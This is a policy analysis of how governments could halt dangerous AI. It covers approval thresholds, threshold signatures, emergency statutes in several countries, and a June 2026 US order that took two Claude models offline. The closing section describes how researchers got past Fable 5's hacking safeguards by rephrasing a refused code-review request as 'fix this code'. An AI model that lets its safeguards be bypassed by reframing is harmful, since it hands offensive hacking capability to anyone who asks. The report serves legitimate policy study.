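Suppose that half the time all three people rely so heavily on the briefing that they give the same answer, and that the rest of the time they judge independently. When they rely on the briefing this way, the group is no better than one person, and the false-halt rate is 0.1 whatever k is. If two of the three must agree, the overall rate is 0.5 × 0.028 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.064, more than double the 0.028 for fully independent judgments. A unanimity rule loses far more of its protection, because its rate rises from 0.001 to about 0.05. In real emergencies, the two-of-three rule now produces an order 85% of the time instead of 90%.

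The shared briefing halves the differences between the rules in both real emergencies and false alarms, so the cut-offs of 48 and 1.3 do not change, but the choice of k matters half as much. If officials always relied on the briefing, k would affect only the delay. A second source of evidence, such as a cloud provider's traffic records alongside the developer's logs, may therefore be worth more than a third official. It would also help against tampering, because doctoring one briefing would otherwise be enough to cause or prevent a halt.

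### Delay, absence and succession

An order can't take effect until the last required official approves it. Suppose all three officials will eventually approve, each after 30 minutes on average, and that an official who has not yet answered is as likely to answer in the next minute as at the start. The first approval then arrives after 10 minutes on average, the second after 25 and the third after 55. The third approval adds more delay than the first two together, and in the earlier calculation requiring it was justified only if a false halt was nearly as bad as a missed emergency.

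If each official has a 20% chance of being out of reach, the chance that two of three approve a shutdown in a real emergency drops from 0.896 to 0.705, and the chance that all three do drops to 0.262. Giving each official one deputy, equally likely to be reachable, recovers most of the loss for two of three, raising the chance to 0.864. But the list of deputies has to be current, and operators have to know who is on it, or a halt could stall while they argue over whether a junior minister has the authority to approve it.

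When officials are missing, adding deputies seems safer than lowering k, because it keeps the number of required approvals the same. Lowering k so that one survivor can act for all of them protects against an attack that kills or isolates the others, much as Eisenhower's advance permissions did. But it also gives anyone who wants a halt, and has one official on their side, a reason to cut the others off.

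### Chains of approval and agencies that act alone

The officials in these examples all consider the alarm at the same time, as a committee does. Sah and Stiglitz compare committees with two other arrangements. In a hierarchy, each level considers only the proposals that the level below has approved, so everyone must approve and k equals n. In a polyarchy, a proposal that one unit rejects can go to another, so a single approval is enough and k equals 1.

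An AI warning may have to pass through a hierarchy in which everyone must agree, even if nobody thought of it as a voting rule. If an engineer must convince a manager, who must convince a chief executive, who must convince a minister, four people have to say yes. If each says yes to a real emergency with a probability of 0.8, a real emergency leads to an order only 41% of the time. South Korea's law comes close to a polyarchy, since any central agency can demand a shutdown on its own. If ten agencies each independently misjudged a false alarm 10% of the time, at least one would demand a shutdown in 65% of false alarms.

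Chains and separate agencies take less effort than committees because fewer people examine each case, and Sah and Stiglitz find that this advantage grows as evaluation becomes more expensive. In an emergency, though, time probably matters more than staff costs. By their account, a committee is fastest because its members work simultaneously, and a chain is slowest.

In an earlier working paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be more plausible. But they were writing about economic projects, and polyarchies do better when more of the proposals are good. If 95% of alarms are false, a polyarchy is the better choice only if missing an emergency would be very harmful. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, concludes that using either pure form usually involves some inefficiency. That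 is consistent with the wide middle range in which requiring two of three people to agree was best.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why letting any one party act alone leads to too much action. In one example, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one overestimates the benefits and goes ahead, which affects all twenty. This can happen even if no country is selfish or biased, because the country with the most favourable estimate acts, and the most favourable of many estimates is usually too high. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, as Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*.

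In their model, each of N parties estimates the value of an action as V + d, where V is the true value and d is a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the chance that at least one party acts is 1 − Φ(−V)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance that an error falls below x. For a harmful action with V = −1, a single party would act about 16% of the time. With four parties, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and it approaches certainty as more join.

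A halt that any one regulator can order fits this pattern, consistent with the 27% false-halt rate when any one of three can order it. Bostrom and his co-authors consider several remedies. The parties could share their evidence first, although that takes time and may not end the disagreement. Each could instead require a higher estimated value before acting alone. In a version of the model where harmful and beneficial actions are equally likely, a party that is the only one able to act should do so whenever it estimates the action's value to be above zero. With two parties, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

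The example of the three officials shows why the bar is higher. An official who is convinced by the alarm but doesn't know the others' views should put the chance of a real emergency at about 30%. Under a one-of-three rule, however, that official's approval changes the outcome only if the other two have said no, in which case the chance of a real emergency is about 2%. An official who understood this would approve a shutdown only if a missed emergency were about 48 times as bad as a false halt, but few people would work that out in the middle of the night.

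The third remedy is to hand the decision to the group, one member or an institution. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), sums this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the group's bias towards acting, but everyone would be exposed to that person's mistakes. A k-of-n rule does better because it counts several judgements and lets each official vote without guessing what the others think.

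There are two reasons not to take the unilateralist's curse as a general argument against easy halts. First, the curse is milder for actions that people can undo, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, though they warn of wasted effort and of parties repeatedly reversing each other. Second, past experience does not clearly favour conformity. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this.

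The other reason is that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when one party can block what the rest want to do. One example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A rule that every approver must agree to a halt gives each of them a veto. In practice every operator has one too, since the company least worried about a dangerous model can keep running it after all the others have stopped. Requiring wide agreement before a halt and letting any single company carry on would both make a dangerous model more likely to keep running.

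A staged rule would deal with much of this. Any one approver could order a halt that lapses after two hours unless a second approver confirms it. A low k makes sense for the first step because a mistaken short halt would do little harm, and a longer halt would still need two people. In the three-official example, though, 27% of false alarms would still cause a two-hour interruption, and if alarms came every week, operators might stop taking them seriously. Restarting after a longer halt would need its own rule.

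### Secret sharing and threshold signatures

A law can require two of three officials to approve a shutdown, but the operator who receives the order needs a way to check that they did. The issuer can sign the order digitally with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. But if one official holds the whole private key, that person can issue valid-looking orders alone, whatever the law requires.

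Mechanical locks are a poor way to require several people to act together. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's alternative uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

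Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three officials should be able to recover it. The dealer picks a random slope, say 4, and uses the line 7 + 4x. To hide the secret properly, all the sums use remainders after division by 17, so numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. The line gives 11 at x = 1, 15 at x = 2, and 19 at x = 3, which wraps round to 2. The officials receive 11, 15 and 2. The first two can subtract 11 from 15 to find the slope, 4, then subtract 4 from 11 to recover 7. An official who has only the 11 learns nothing about the secret, because every secret from 0 to 16 fits that point with exactly one slope, and all seventeen are equally likely.

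A real key is a far larger number, and requiring three people means using a curve with a squared term instead of a line. In general, a k-of-n scheme uses a polynomial of degree k − 1. If any three of five shares recover the key, the group can lose two and still recover it, and a thief who steals two learns nothing. The dealer can also issue new shares of the same secret, which makes any that leaked earlier useless. Some people can hold more shares than others. In Shamir's example, a company president has three, each vice-president two and each executive one, and signing a cheque takes three. Similarly, a head of government with three shares could order a shutdown alone, while three regulators with one share each would have to act together.

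Setting k equal to n also carries a practical risk. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, held an election in which three trustees each held part of the key to the results, and all three parts were needed. One trustee lost his part. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the society's statement, in which it called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that nobody could now recover the result. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the society decided to repeat the vote with a two-of-three rule. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, a three-of-three rule fails about 6% of the time and a two-of-three rule about 0.1%. However, the new rule allows two trustees to collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

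Another weakness of plain secret sharing is that the machine that combines the shares briefly holds the whole key and could keep a copy. Threshold signatures avoid this. As ICMC's *Threshold Cryptography* (2026), a conference talk summary, explains, each signer uses a share to compute part of a signature, the parts combine into one that the recipient checks in the ordinary way, and the parties never reconstruct the key. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues published a specification for one such scheme, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. Its signers exchange messages in two rounds, which computers can finish in moments once the people have agreed. An earlier draft, IRTF's *FROST* (2022), states that the general condition for security is that an attacker controls fewer signers than the threshold.

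The technique is still being standardized. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, is collecting threshold schemes for evaluation and scheduled 24 preview talks on them between 30 September and 13 October 2026. FROST uses a type of signature that a large quantum computer could forge. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (2026) presents the first threshold scheme fully compatible with ML-DSA, a standard signature designed to resist such attacks. A government could now build a system that lets any two of three keyholders sign a shutdown order, but it might have to replace the system within a few years.

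### The internet's root key

The domain name system, which turns website names into network addresses, has depended on a k-of-n rule since 2010. Its root key is a master key that lets computers check that the addresses they receive are genuine. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the system, keeps the key in special hardware at two guarded sites in California and Virginia. IANA is the ICANN unit that runs the key. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate that hardware. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN. Rebuilding the key that protects the backups requires five of the seven people who hold shares of it. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, organisers always try to have at least four officers present in case one cannot finish.

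The system has worked through many ceremonies, including a change of the root key on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's internet domain, reports that the switch went as planned, though ICANN was assessing reports that some systems were affected.

It has also nearly failed for reasons unrelated to mathematics. In February 2020, a safe would not open the day before a ceremony, and workers spent about twenty hours drilling into it (Davies, head of IANA, in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*). Two months later, the pandemic kept the outside officers at home, so four of them handed their credentials to staff, who held the ceremony while the officers watched remotely. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says that the credentials went to different employees and that the team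 would produce nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody had to meet again that year.

When IANA first suggested using the credentials without their holders, or drilling open the boxes that contained them, Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the model. The objection has merit, because although the machine still received enough cards, the people holding them worked for the organisation that the officers were supposed to check. The cards' secret number would not have stopped anyone, since IANA's policy sets it to 11223344 for every card, so the protection comes from who has the cards and the keys to the boxes, and from how many people are watching.

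A shutdown would also leave far less time than an IANA ceremony. IANA must be able to arrange one at thirty days' notice, and it normally starts planning six months ahead. Officials who had to approve a shutdown within minutes would need to sign from wherever they were, so they would keep their shares on devices they carried. Such devices are easier to lose or steal than a card in a deposit box.

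### What cryptography cannot do

A valid threshold signature proves that someone used at least k shares, but not that the officials understood the evidence or were free from threats. Three deceived officials can produce a valid order. The signature also cannot make a recipient comply. An operator can verify the order and still leave the machines on, and a thief running stolen weights would have no reason to check for orders. Nor can it prevent a halt that too few people approved, because an operator who can reach the power switch needs no signature.

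Designers could instead build machines that stop unless they receive a fresh signature every day. If five of seven officials had to sign each renewal, any three could stop the machines by declining. In general, if k of n officials had to sign, any n − k + 1 could stop them. Shamir noted in 1979 that a suitable k and n can give a majority the power to act and a large enough minority the power to block. Losing too many keys would also stop the machines, so the cryptographers' three-of-three mistake would have switched everything off. The scheme would work only on hardware that checks for the signature, and an operator with older machines, or with the skill to remove the check, could keep a model running without anyone's approval.

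## Emergency powers that presidents and ministers already hold

A properly signed shutdown order has little effect if the law doesn't oblige operators to obey it. South Korea and Vietnam have given agencies the power to halt AI, but most other governments would have to find that power in laws written for wars, floods, sanctions or power cuts.

In the United States, the usual first step is to declare a national emergency. The declaration does little by itself. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), it may let the president use powers in other statutes, and the National Emergencies Act, which governs declarations, contains few limits. Apart from the export control law behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic, four statutes look most useful for stopping AI, and not all of them require a declaration.

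| Power | Who decides | Required finding | What an order can reach | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 706, wires | President | A proclaimed state or threat of war | Facilities for wire communication | At most six months after the war or threat ends |
| Communications Act, section 706, radio | President | A proclaimed war, disaster or other national emergency | Radio stations and some navigation transmitters | No fixed limit |
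| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President | A declared emergency over an unusual threat that comes mainly from abroad | Property and transactions in which a foreigner has an interest | After a year unless the president renews it, or earlier if the president or a new law ends it |
| Defense Production Act | President | The order would promote the national defence | Contracts, materials, services and facilities | No fixed limit on an order, but Congress must keep renewing the Act |
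| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Secretary of Energy | War, or an emergency such as a shortage of electricity | Generation, delivery and transmission of electricity | 90 days, renewable, if the order conflicts with environmental law |

All of these powers are forms of sole authority. The sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, requires the president to consult Congress first where possible, but the president does not need anyone else's approval.

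### Section 706 and the "internet kill switch"

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest thing the president has to an off switch. It lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication" and remove its equipment (U.S. Code, *Title 47*). Congress added this power over wire communication in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor. The president had held a similar power during the First World War, but it had lapsed, according to the committee report in the U.S. Congressional Serial Set. The power over radio is older, and an early Department of Justice opinion concluded that the president could use it to stop a station from sending abroad any message harmful to national security.

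A data centre's fibre-optic links are probably wire facilities, so a president could try to close them. This would cut off a model's customers, but the processors inside are not obviously part of a wire facility, and a training run might continue. A bigger obstacle is that the wire power requires a war. The text does not require the war to be connected with the facility, so a president might cite the war with Iran, though a court could well treat that as a pretext. The radio power is available in any national emergency, but a server is not a radio station, and the section covers other radiating devices only if they could guide a ship or aircraft from more than five miles away.

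A company that refuses faces a fine of at most $5,000 under the section itself, although general sentencing law may raise that. Individuals risk a year in prison, or twenty if they meant to harm the United States.

Congress came close to rewriting this power in 2010. Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, which would have let the president declare a cyber emergency. A new federal centre could then have ordered critical infrastructure companies to take emergency measures for 30 days at a time. Opponents called it an internet kill switch. The sponsors answered that section 706 already gave the president a broader and cruder power, which their bill would narrow by requiring the least disruptive measures. But the public saw the bill's narrower power as a new one and paid much less attention to the older, vaguer power in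 section 706. In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off nearly all of the country's internet access during mass protests, which weakened the sponsors' case. Their revised bill, a few weeks later, stated that no official had authority to shut down the internet. Neither version passed, and section 706 stayed as it was.

### Sanctions law after the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The ruling weakens the legal basis for a shutdown order less than one might expect, because the Act is ordinarily used to stop transactions. Its list of what the president may do with foreign-linked property includes "prevent or prohibit" but does not mention taxes.

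Part of the ruling still matters for AI. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear wording before they accept that Congress has delegated a highly consequential power. The government asked for an exception for emergency statutes, but Roberts refused, quoting an earlier justice's remark that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". This part is not a majority holding, because only two colleagues joined it and three others reached the same result by ordinary reading of the text. But a lawyer defending an order to switch off most of the country's AI would have to expect challengers to invoke the doctrine.

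The Act's foreign element is harder to satisfy. The Act would fit fairly well if a Chinese company's model began attacking American systems from rented servers in Virginia, but badly if an American company's model had simply malfunctioned. Foreign customers or shareholders might supply the necessary foreign interest in the property, but the malfunction would still not be a threat from abroad.

Congress has also exempted "informational materials" from the Act. In 2020 two federal courts blocked President Trump's orders against the video app TikTok, partly on that ground. A developer could argue that its model's answers deserve the same protection.

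These emergencies are also hard to end. The president can renew one every year, and Congress can terminate it only by passing a law, which the president may veto. The first emergency under the Act, declared over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979, is still in force.

### The Defense Production Act

In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates the Act's main powers. One lets the government have its orders for a product filled first, which is routine and doesn't help to stop anything. Another lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for the national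 defence.

The allocation power, read literally, might be enough for a shutdown, because the president could reserve the chips in large data centres for ordinary computing and allot none to AI. The government rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian production during the Korean War, but it has barely used the power since. Rozenshtein thinks a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products.

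A Mercatus Center study interprets the Act as a law for making sure that critical technology is available when the country needs it. Hegseth's threat fit that purpose, as did the administration's decision in October 2026 to use the Act to raise fuel output, reported in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. President Biden did use the Act's information-gathering provisions to make AI companies report on training and safety tests. That makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act has nothing to do with AI, but requiring companies to report is very different from requiring them to stop.

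Rozenshtein expects a company that disputes an order to comply under protest, because refusing is a crime, and to ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days to get. That sequence would suit a shutdown, because the systems would be off while the judge decided.

However, the Act may not be available for long. It was due to expire at the end of September 2026, and Congress extended it only until stopgap funding ends, on 11 December at the latest, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the spending law, *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed the law in early September. It would be unwise to base a national emergency plan on a power that Congress renews for ten weeks at a time.

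### Emergency orders to the grid

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is the only one of the four powers that officials have recently used on data centres. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 16*, the Secretary of Energy can act "with or without notice, hearing, or report" and may require whatever generation, delivery or transmission of electricity will best meet the emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events that led to such orders between 2000 and 1 October 2026, 23 of them caused by weather.

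During a winter storm in January 2026, the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) order let the Texas grid operator direct data centres and other large customers to run their backup generators as a last resort. Other grid operators received similar orders. So the energy secretary can already act on data centres through grid operators. But these orders were meant to free up electricity while the data centres kept running, and it is unclear how many generators ever started. The department has no recorded experience of ordering power stations to reduce their output, let alone of cutting off a class of customers.

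In September 2026 a federal appeals court narrowed the energy secretary's emergency power. It struck down an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open past its planned retirement, and held that the secretary may act only on a risk to the grid that calls for an immediate federal response. An AI system helping someone build a weapon would not pose such a risk, so the secretary could not use this power to shut it down.

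If the AI were attacking the grid, a separate provision, section 215A, would fit better. The president must first declare a grid security emergency, and the secretary may then order whatever is necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical electrical infrastructure, as the department's rule in the Federal Register (2018) explains. Orders last 15 days and are renewable. The secretary can issue them to the infrastructure's owners and to its users, which might include a large data centre.

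### Youngstown and an order to stop every large data centre

A president who found no suitable statute might claim that the constitution gave him the power. The leading case on that claim is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War and hours before a planned steel strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could not. The Defense Production Act contained a procedure for taking property, but the government had called that procedure too cumbersome for the crisis.

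Courts still rely on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has done:

- When Congress has authorised an action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
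- When the action goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb", and he can rely only on powers that the constitution gives him and Congress cannot remove.

Truman's seizure went against the will of Congress, which in 1947 had considered giving the president the power to seize plants in labour disputes and voted it down. Being commander-in-chief of the armed forces didn't justify the seizure either. Jackson wrote that it did not make the president commander-in-chief of the country's industries.

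Suppose a president ordered every large data centre in the country to stop. If he had proclaimed a threat of war and closed only their network links, he could claim congressional authorisation under section 706. If he used the allocation power to stop the machines themselves, he would need a court to read the Defense Production Act very broadly to make the same claim. With no statute to cite, he would be in the zone of twilight at best. His case would be strongest if the systems were taking part in an attack and the halt was short, because presidents have some power to repel sudden attacks without waiting for Congress.

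An order based on a forecast, with no attack under way, would be much harder to defend in court. Congress has allowed the president to close wire facilities only during war or a threat of war, which suggests it meant to withhold the power at other times. An order covering whole data centres would also stop everything else they host, and the president would struggle to show that this was necessary. Under present law, he would probably lose unless the judge could already see the danger.

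New legislation could strengthen or weaken a president's position. If Congress passed a shutdown law with conditions, an order that failed to meet them would go against Congress's expressed will, whereas today the same order might fall in the zone of twilight. A vote to reject such a law would also weaken the president's position, as the 1947 vote weakened Truman's.

Truman lost in the district court after three weeks and in the Supreme Court after eight. That is fast for litigation, but a mistaken halt could do most of its damage before a court rules. A judge could also suspend a halt that was badly needed.

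### Britain's emergency regulations

Britain has a more general power than any in the American statutes. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make emergency regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament. The monarch makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the monarch would cause serious delay.

An emergency means an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, through war or terrorism, national security. Threats to human welfare include loss of life and disruption to supplies of money, energy or health care, so a dangerous AI could qualify. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The regulations must be necessary and urgently needed, and ministers may use them only where existing laws might be too slow or not effective enough. Each measure must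 be proportionate. These conditions are much easier to meet during an attack than when there is only a warning that a model might become dangerous next year.

Regulations can prohibit specified activities and confiscate property, with or without compensation, so they could plausibly require operators to switch off models. The maximum prison sentence they can impose for disobedience is three months. Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. They expire after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can strike them down for breaching human rights law.

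This is close to the staged rule in which one person can order a short halt and others must confirm it. It has not been tried for anything like AI. Ministers did not use Part 2 even against covid-19, relying instead on public health law and a new Act of Parliament.

The government has since sought a narrower power that might be easier to use. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, August 2026) describes amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers order companies in critical sectors, including data centres, to disable or remove a supplier's products on national security grounds. Ministers could bar the company from discussing the order and would not have to tell the supplier. The power is modelled on the removal of Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks. Ministers would have to act against one supplier at a time,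 and making a hospital stop using an AI model would not stop the model from running elsewhere. Secrecy would also be unsuited to a society-wide halt, which everybody would need to know about.

### China

Chinese officials have wider powers and fewer conditions to meet. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, lets governments dealing with an accident or a public health emergency ban the use of equipment and facilities, close premises and suspend business activities that could make the harm spread. If officials classed a dangerous AI system as an accident, they could order a data centre to stop without having to treat it as a telephone exchange or a factory. County governments handle smaller incidents, and the State Council, China's cabinet, handles the most serious. The measures should be proportionate and should end once the danger is under control, but unlike Britain's law, China's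 requires no vote and sets no fixed expiry date.

The Cybersecurity Law also lets officials temporarily restrict network communications in specific regions to protect national security and public order during a major incident, but only if the State Council decides on or approves the restriction. Because the power is limited to specific regions, it is unclear whether it covers a nationwide cut. Years before the law existed, after riots in Urumqi in July 2009, the authorities cut off most internet access in Xinjiang, a region of more than 20 million people, for about ten months. China therefore has both the authority and the capability to cut network access, but very little would correct a mistaken halt except the judgement of the officials who ordered it.

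### India's rules for suspending telecom services

India has switched off digital services more often than almost any other democracy, and it has detailed rules for doing so. The government issued these rules in 2017 and replaced them in 2024 with a version that keeps the main structure.

Only the home secretary of the national government or of a state may order a suspension. These are senior civil servants, not ministers. If neither can act in time, an authorised official of at least joint secretary rank may issue the order, but it lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. The order must give reasons in writing and may last no more than 15 days. A police officer of at least superintendent rank delivers it to a named contact at the telecom company. Under the 2017 rules, a copy had to reach a review committee by the next working day, and the committee had five working days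 to decide whether the order was lawful.

The Supreme Court tightened these rules in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* in January 2020. The government had cut off communications in Jammu and Kashmir the previous August, when it ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor, argued that her paper could not publish. The court held that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet, that an indefinite suspension is unlawful, and that the government must publish its orders so that people can challenge them. Suspensions must be proportionate, and the committee must review them every seven working days. The court did not restore the service, but told officials to review their orders. In May 2020 it again declined to restore fast mobile internet and referred the question to a special committee chaired by the national home secretary. Fast mobile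 internet returned across the region only in February 2021, a year and a half after the shutdown began.

The review has worked badly elsewhere too. A parliamentary committee found in 2021 that neither the telecom department nor the home ministry kept records of shutdowns, so nobody could say whether the shutdowns had achieved anything. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation reported in 2023 that 18 of India's 28 states had shut down the internet at least once in the previous three years, and that 11 of the 18 had not published their orders, although the court required it. Some states cut access to stop cheating in exams. The campaign group Access Now counted 84 shutdowns in India in 2024.

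This is probably partly because the committee's members are senior civil servants from the same government that issued the order. The parliamentary committee wanted to add outsiders such as retired judges. India's experience also suggests that governments order halts more often once it is easy to do so, at least when the people deciding are not the ones harmed. AI might not follow this pattern, because a halt would hurt banks and government departments as well as ordinary users.

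### Whether to rely on general powers

The case for using existing law is reasonable. A president or minister could act immediately, whereas a new statute might take years and could be out of date by the time it passed. A definition of dangerous AI written in 2020 would have missed most of the agents that caused trouble in 2026. Britain's broad wording avoids that problem because it describes the damage and leaves the cause open. An uncertain power can also be useful. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, as saying that the mere availability of a power is sometimes enough to get a result through consultation.

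That works with a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government and has time to talk. It works less well against an operator who thinks the order is illegal and has lawyers who agree. In the United States they might well be right. The four statutes cover an AI system's cables, foreign owners, chips and electricity, but none clearly covers running a model, and an official choosing among them in an emergency could pick the wrong one.

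The general statutes also give little guidance on when to act. They describe the kind of danger that counts, such as an unusual and extraordinary threat, but not how likely it must be or how much disruption is acceptable to prevent it. If one alarm in twenty is real, the decision would depend mostly on those two judgments, and one person would have to make them without an agreed standard.

In the first hour of a shutdown, the most important gap may be the lack of a contact list. An Indian home secretary knows which person at each telecom company will receive the order, and the companies have carried out hundreds of these orders and hold government licences they don't want to lose. No American statute listed here creates a similar set of contacts for AI developers and data centres, and the route through the grid operators has so far been used only for instructions to start generators. A government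 could begin to fix this without a new law by asking the largest AI and data-centre operators for a contact who answers at any hour, and ringing the number from time to time.

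## The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department used export control law instead of an emergency statute. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone that evening. Some organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

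### From a phone call to a shutdown

Mythos models are unusually good at finding unknown flaws in software and combining them into working attacks. In April, Anthropic gave the first one only to selected companies, which used it to patch their own systems. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners and Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards.

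Anthropic and the administration were already fighting over the company's limits on military use of Claude. In February and March the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. A judge found this unlawful in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record for the designation "slim". A second designation, under another statute, was still before an appeals court in September.

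Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic's handling of Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government approved 111 organisations for access and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

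Then researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, found a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and officials referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

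According to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government told the company at 1 p.m. on Friday to take both models down within 90 minutes. Anthropic did not take them down. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

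The letter did not require Anthropic to shut anything down. But when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the ban meant the model could not remain available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point", according to a reporter's post reproduced by Backlist.

### The two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the administration's version the next day. He said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that users could get past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reported his claims that the government then acted reluctantly and that the order was unrelated to earlier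 disputes. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Officials had also asked the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). The NSA was a second reviewer, but it apparently looked at the same evidence.

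Anthropic replied that there was little to fix. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair the flaws. The technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before launch. A source close to the company told Axios that officials knew the release date and did not object.

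Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, thought the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work. According to CEPA (2026), Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code".

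The accounts of the supposed refusal differ less than they seem to. Amodei reportedly asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model, which an official in a hurry could fairly call a refusal. The accounts do conflict on timing. Officials say they spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company, while Anthropic's source describes a sudden call at one o'clock.

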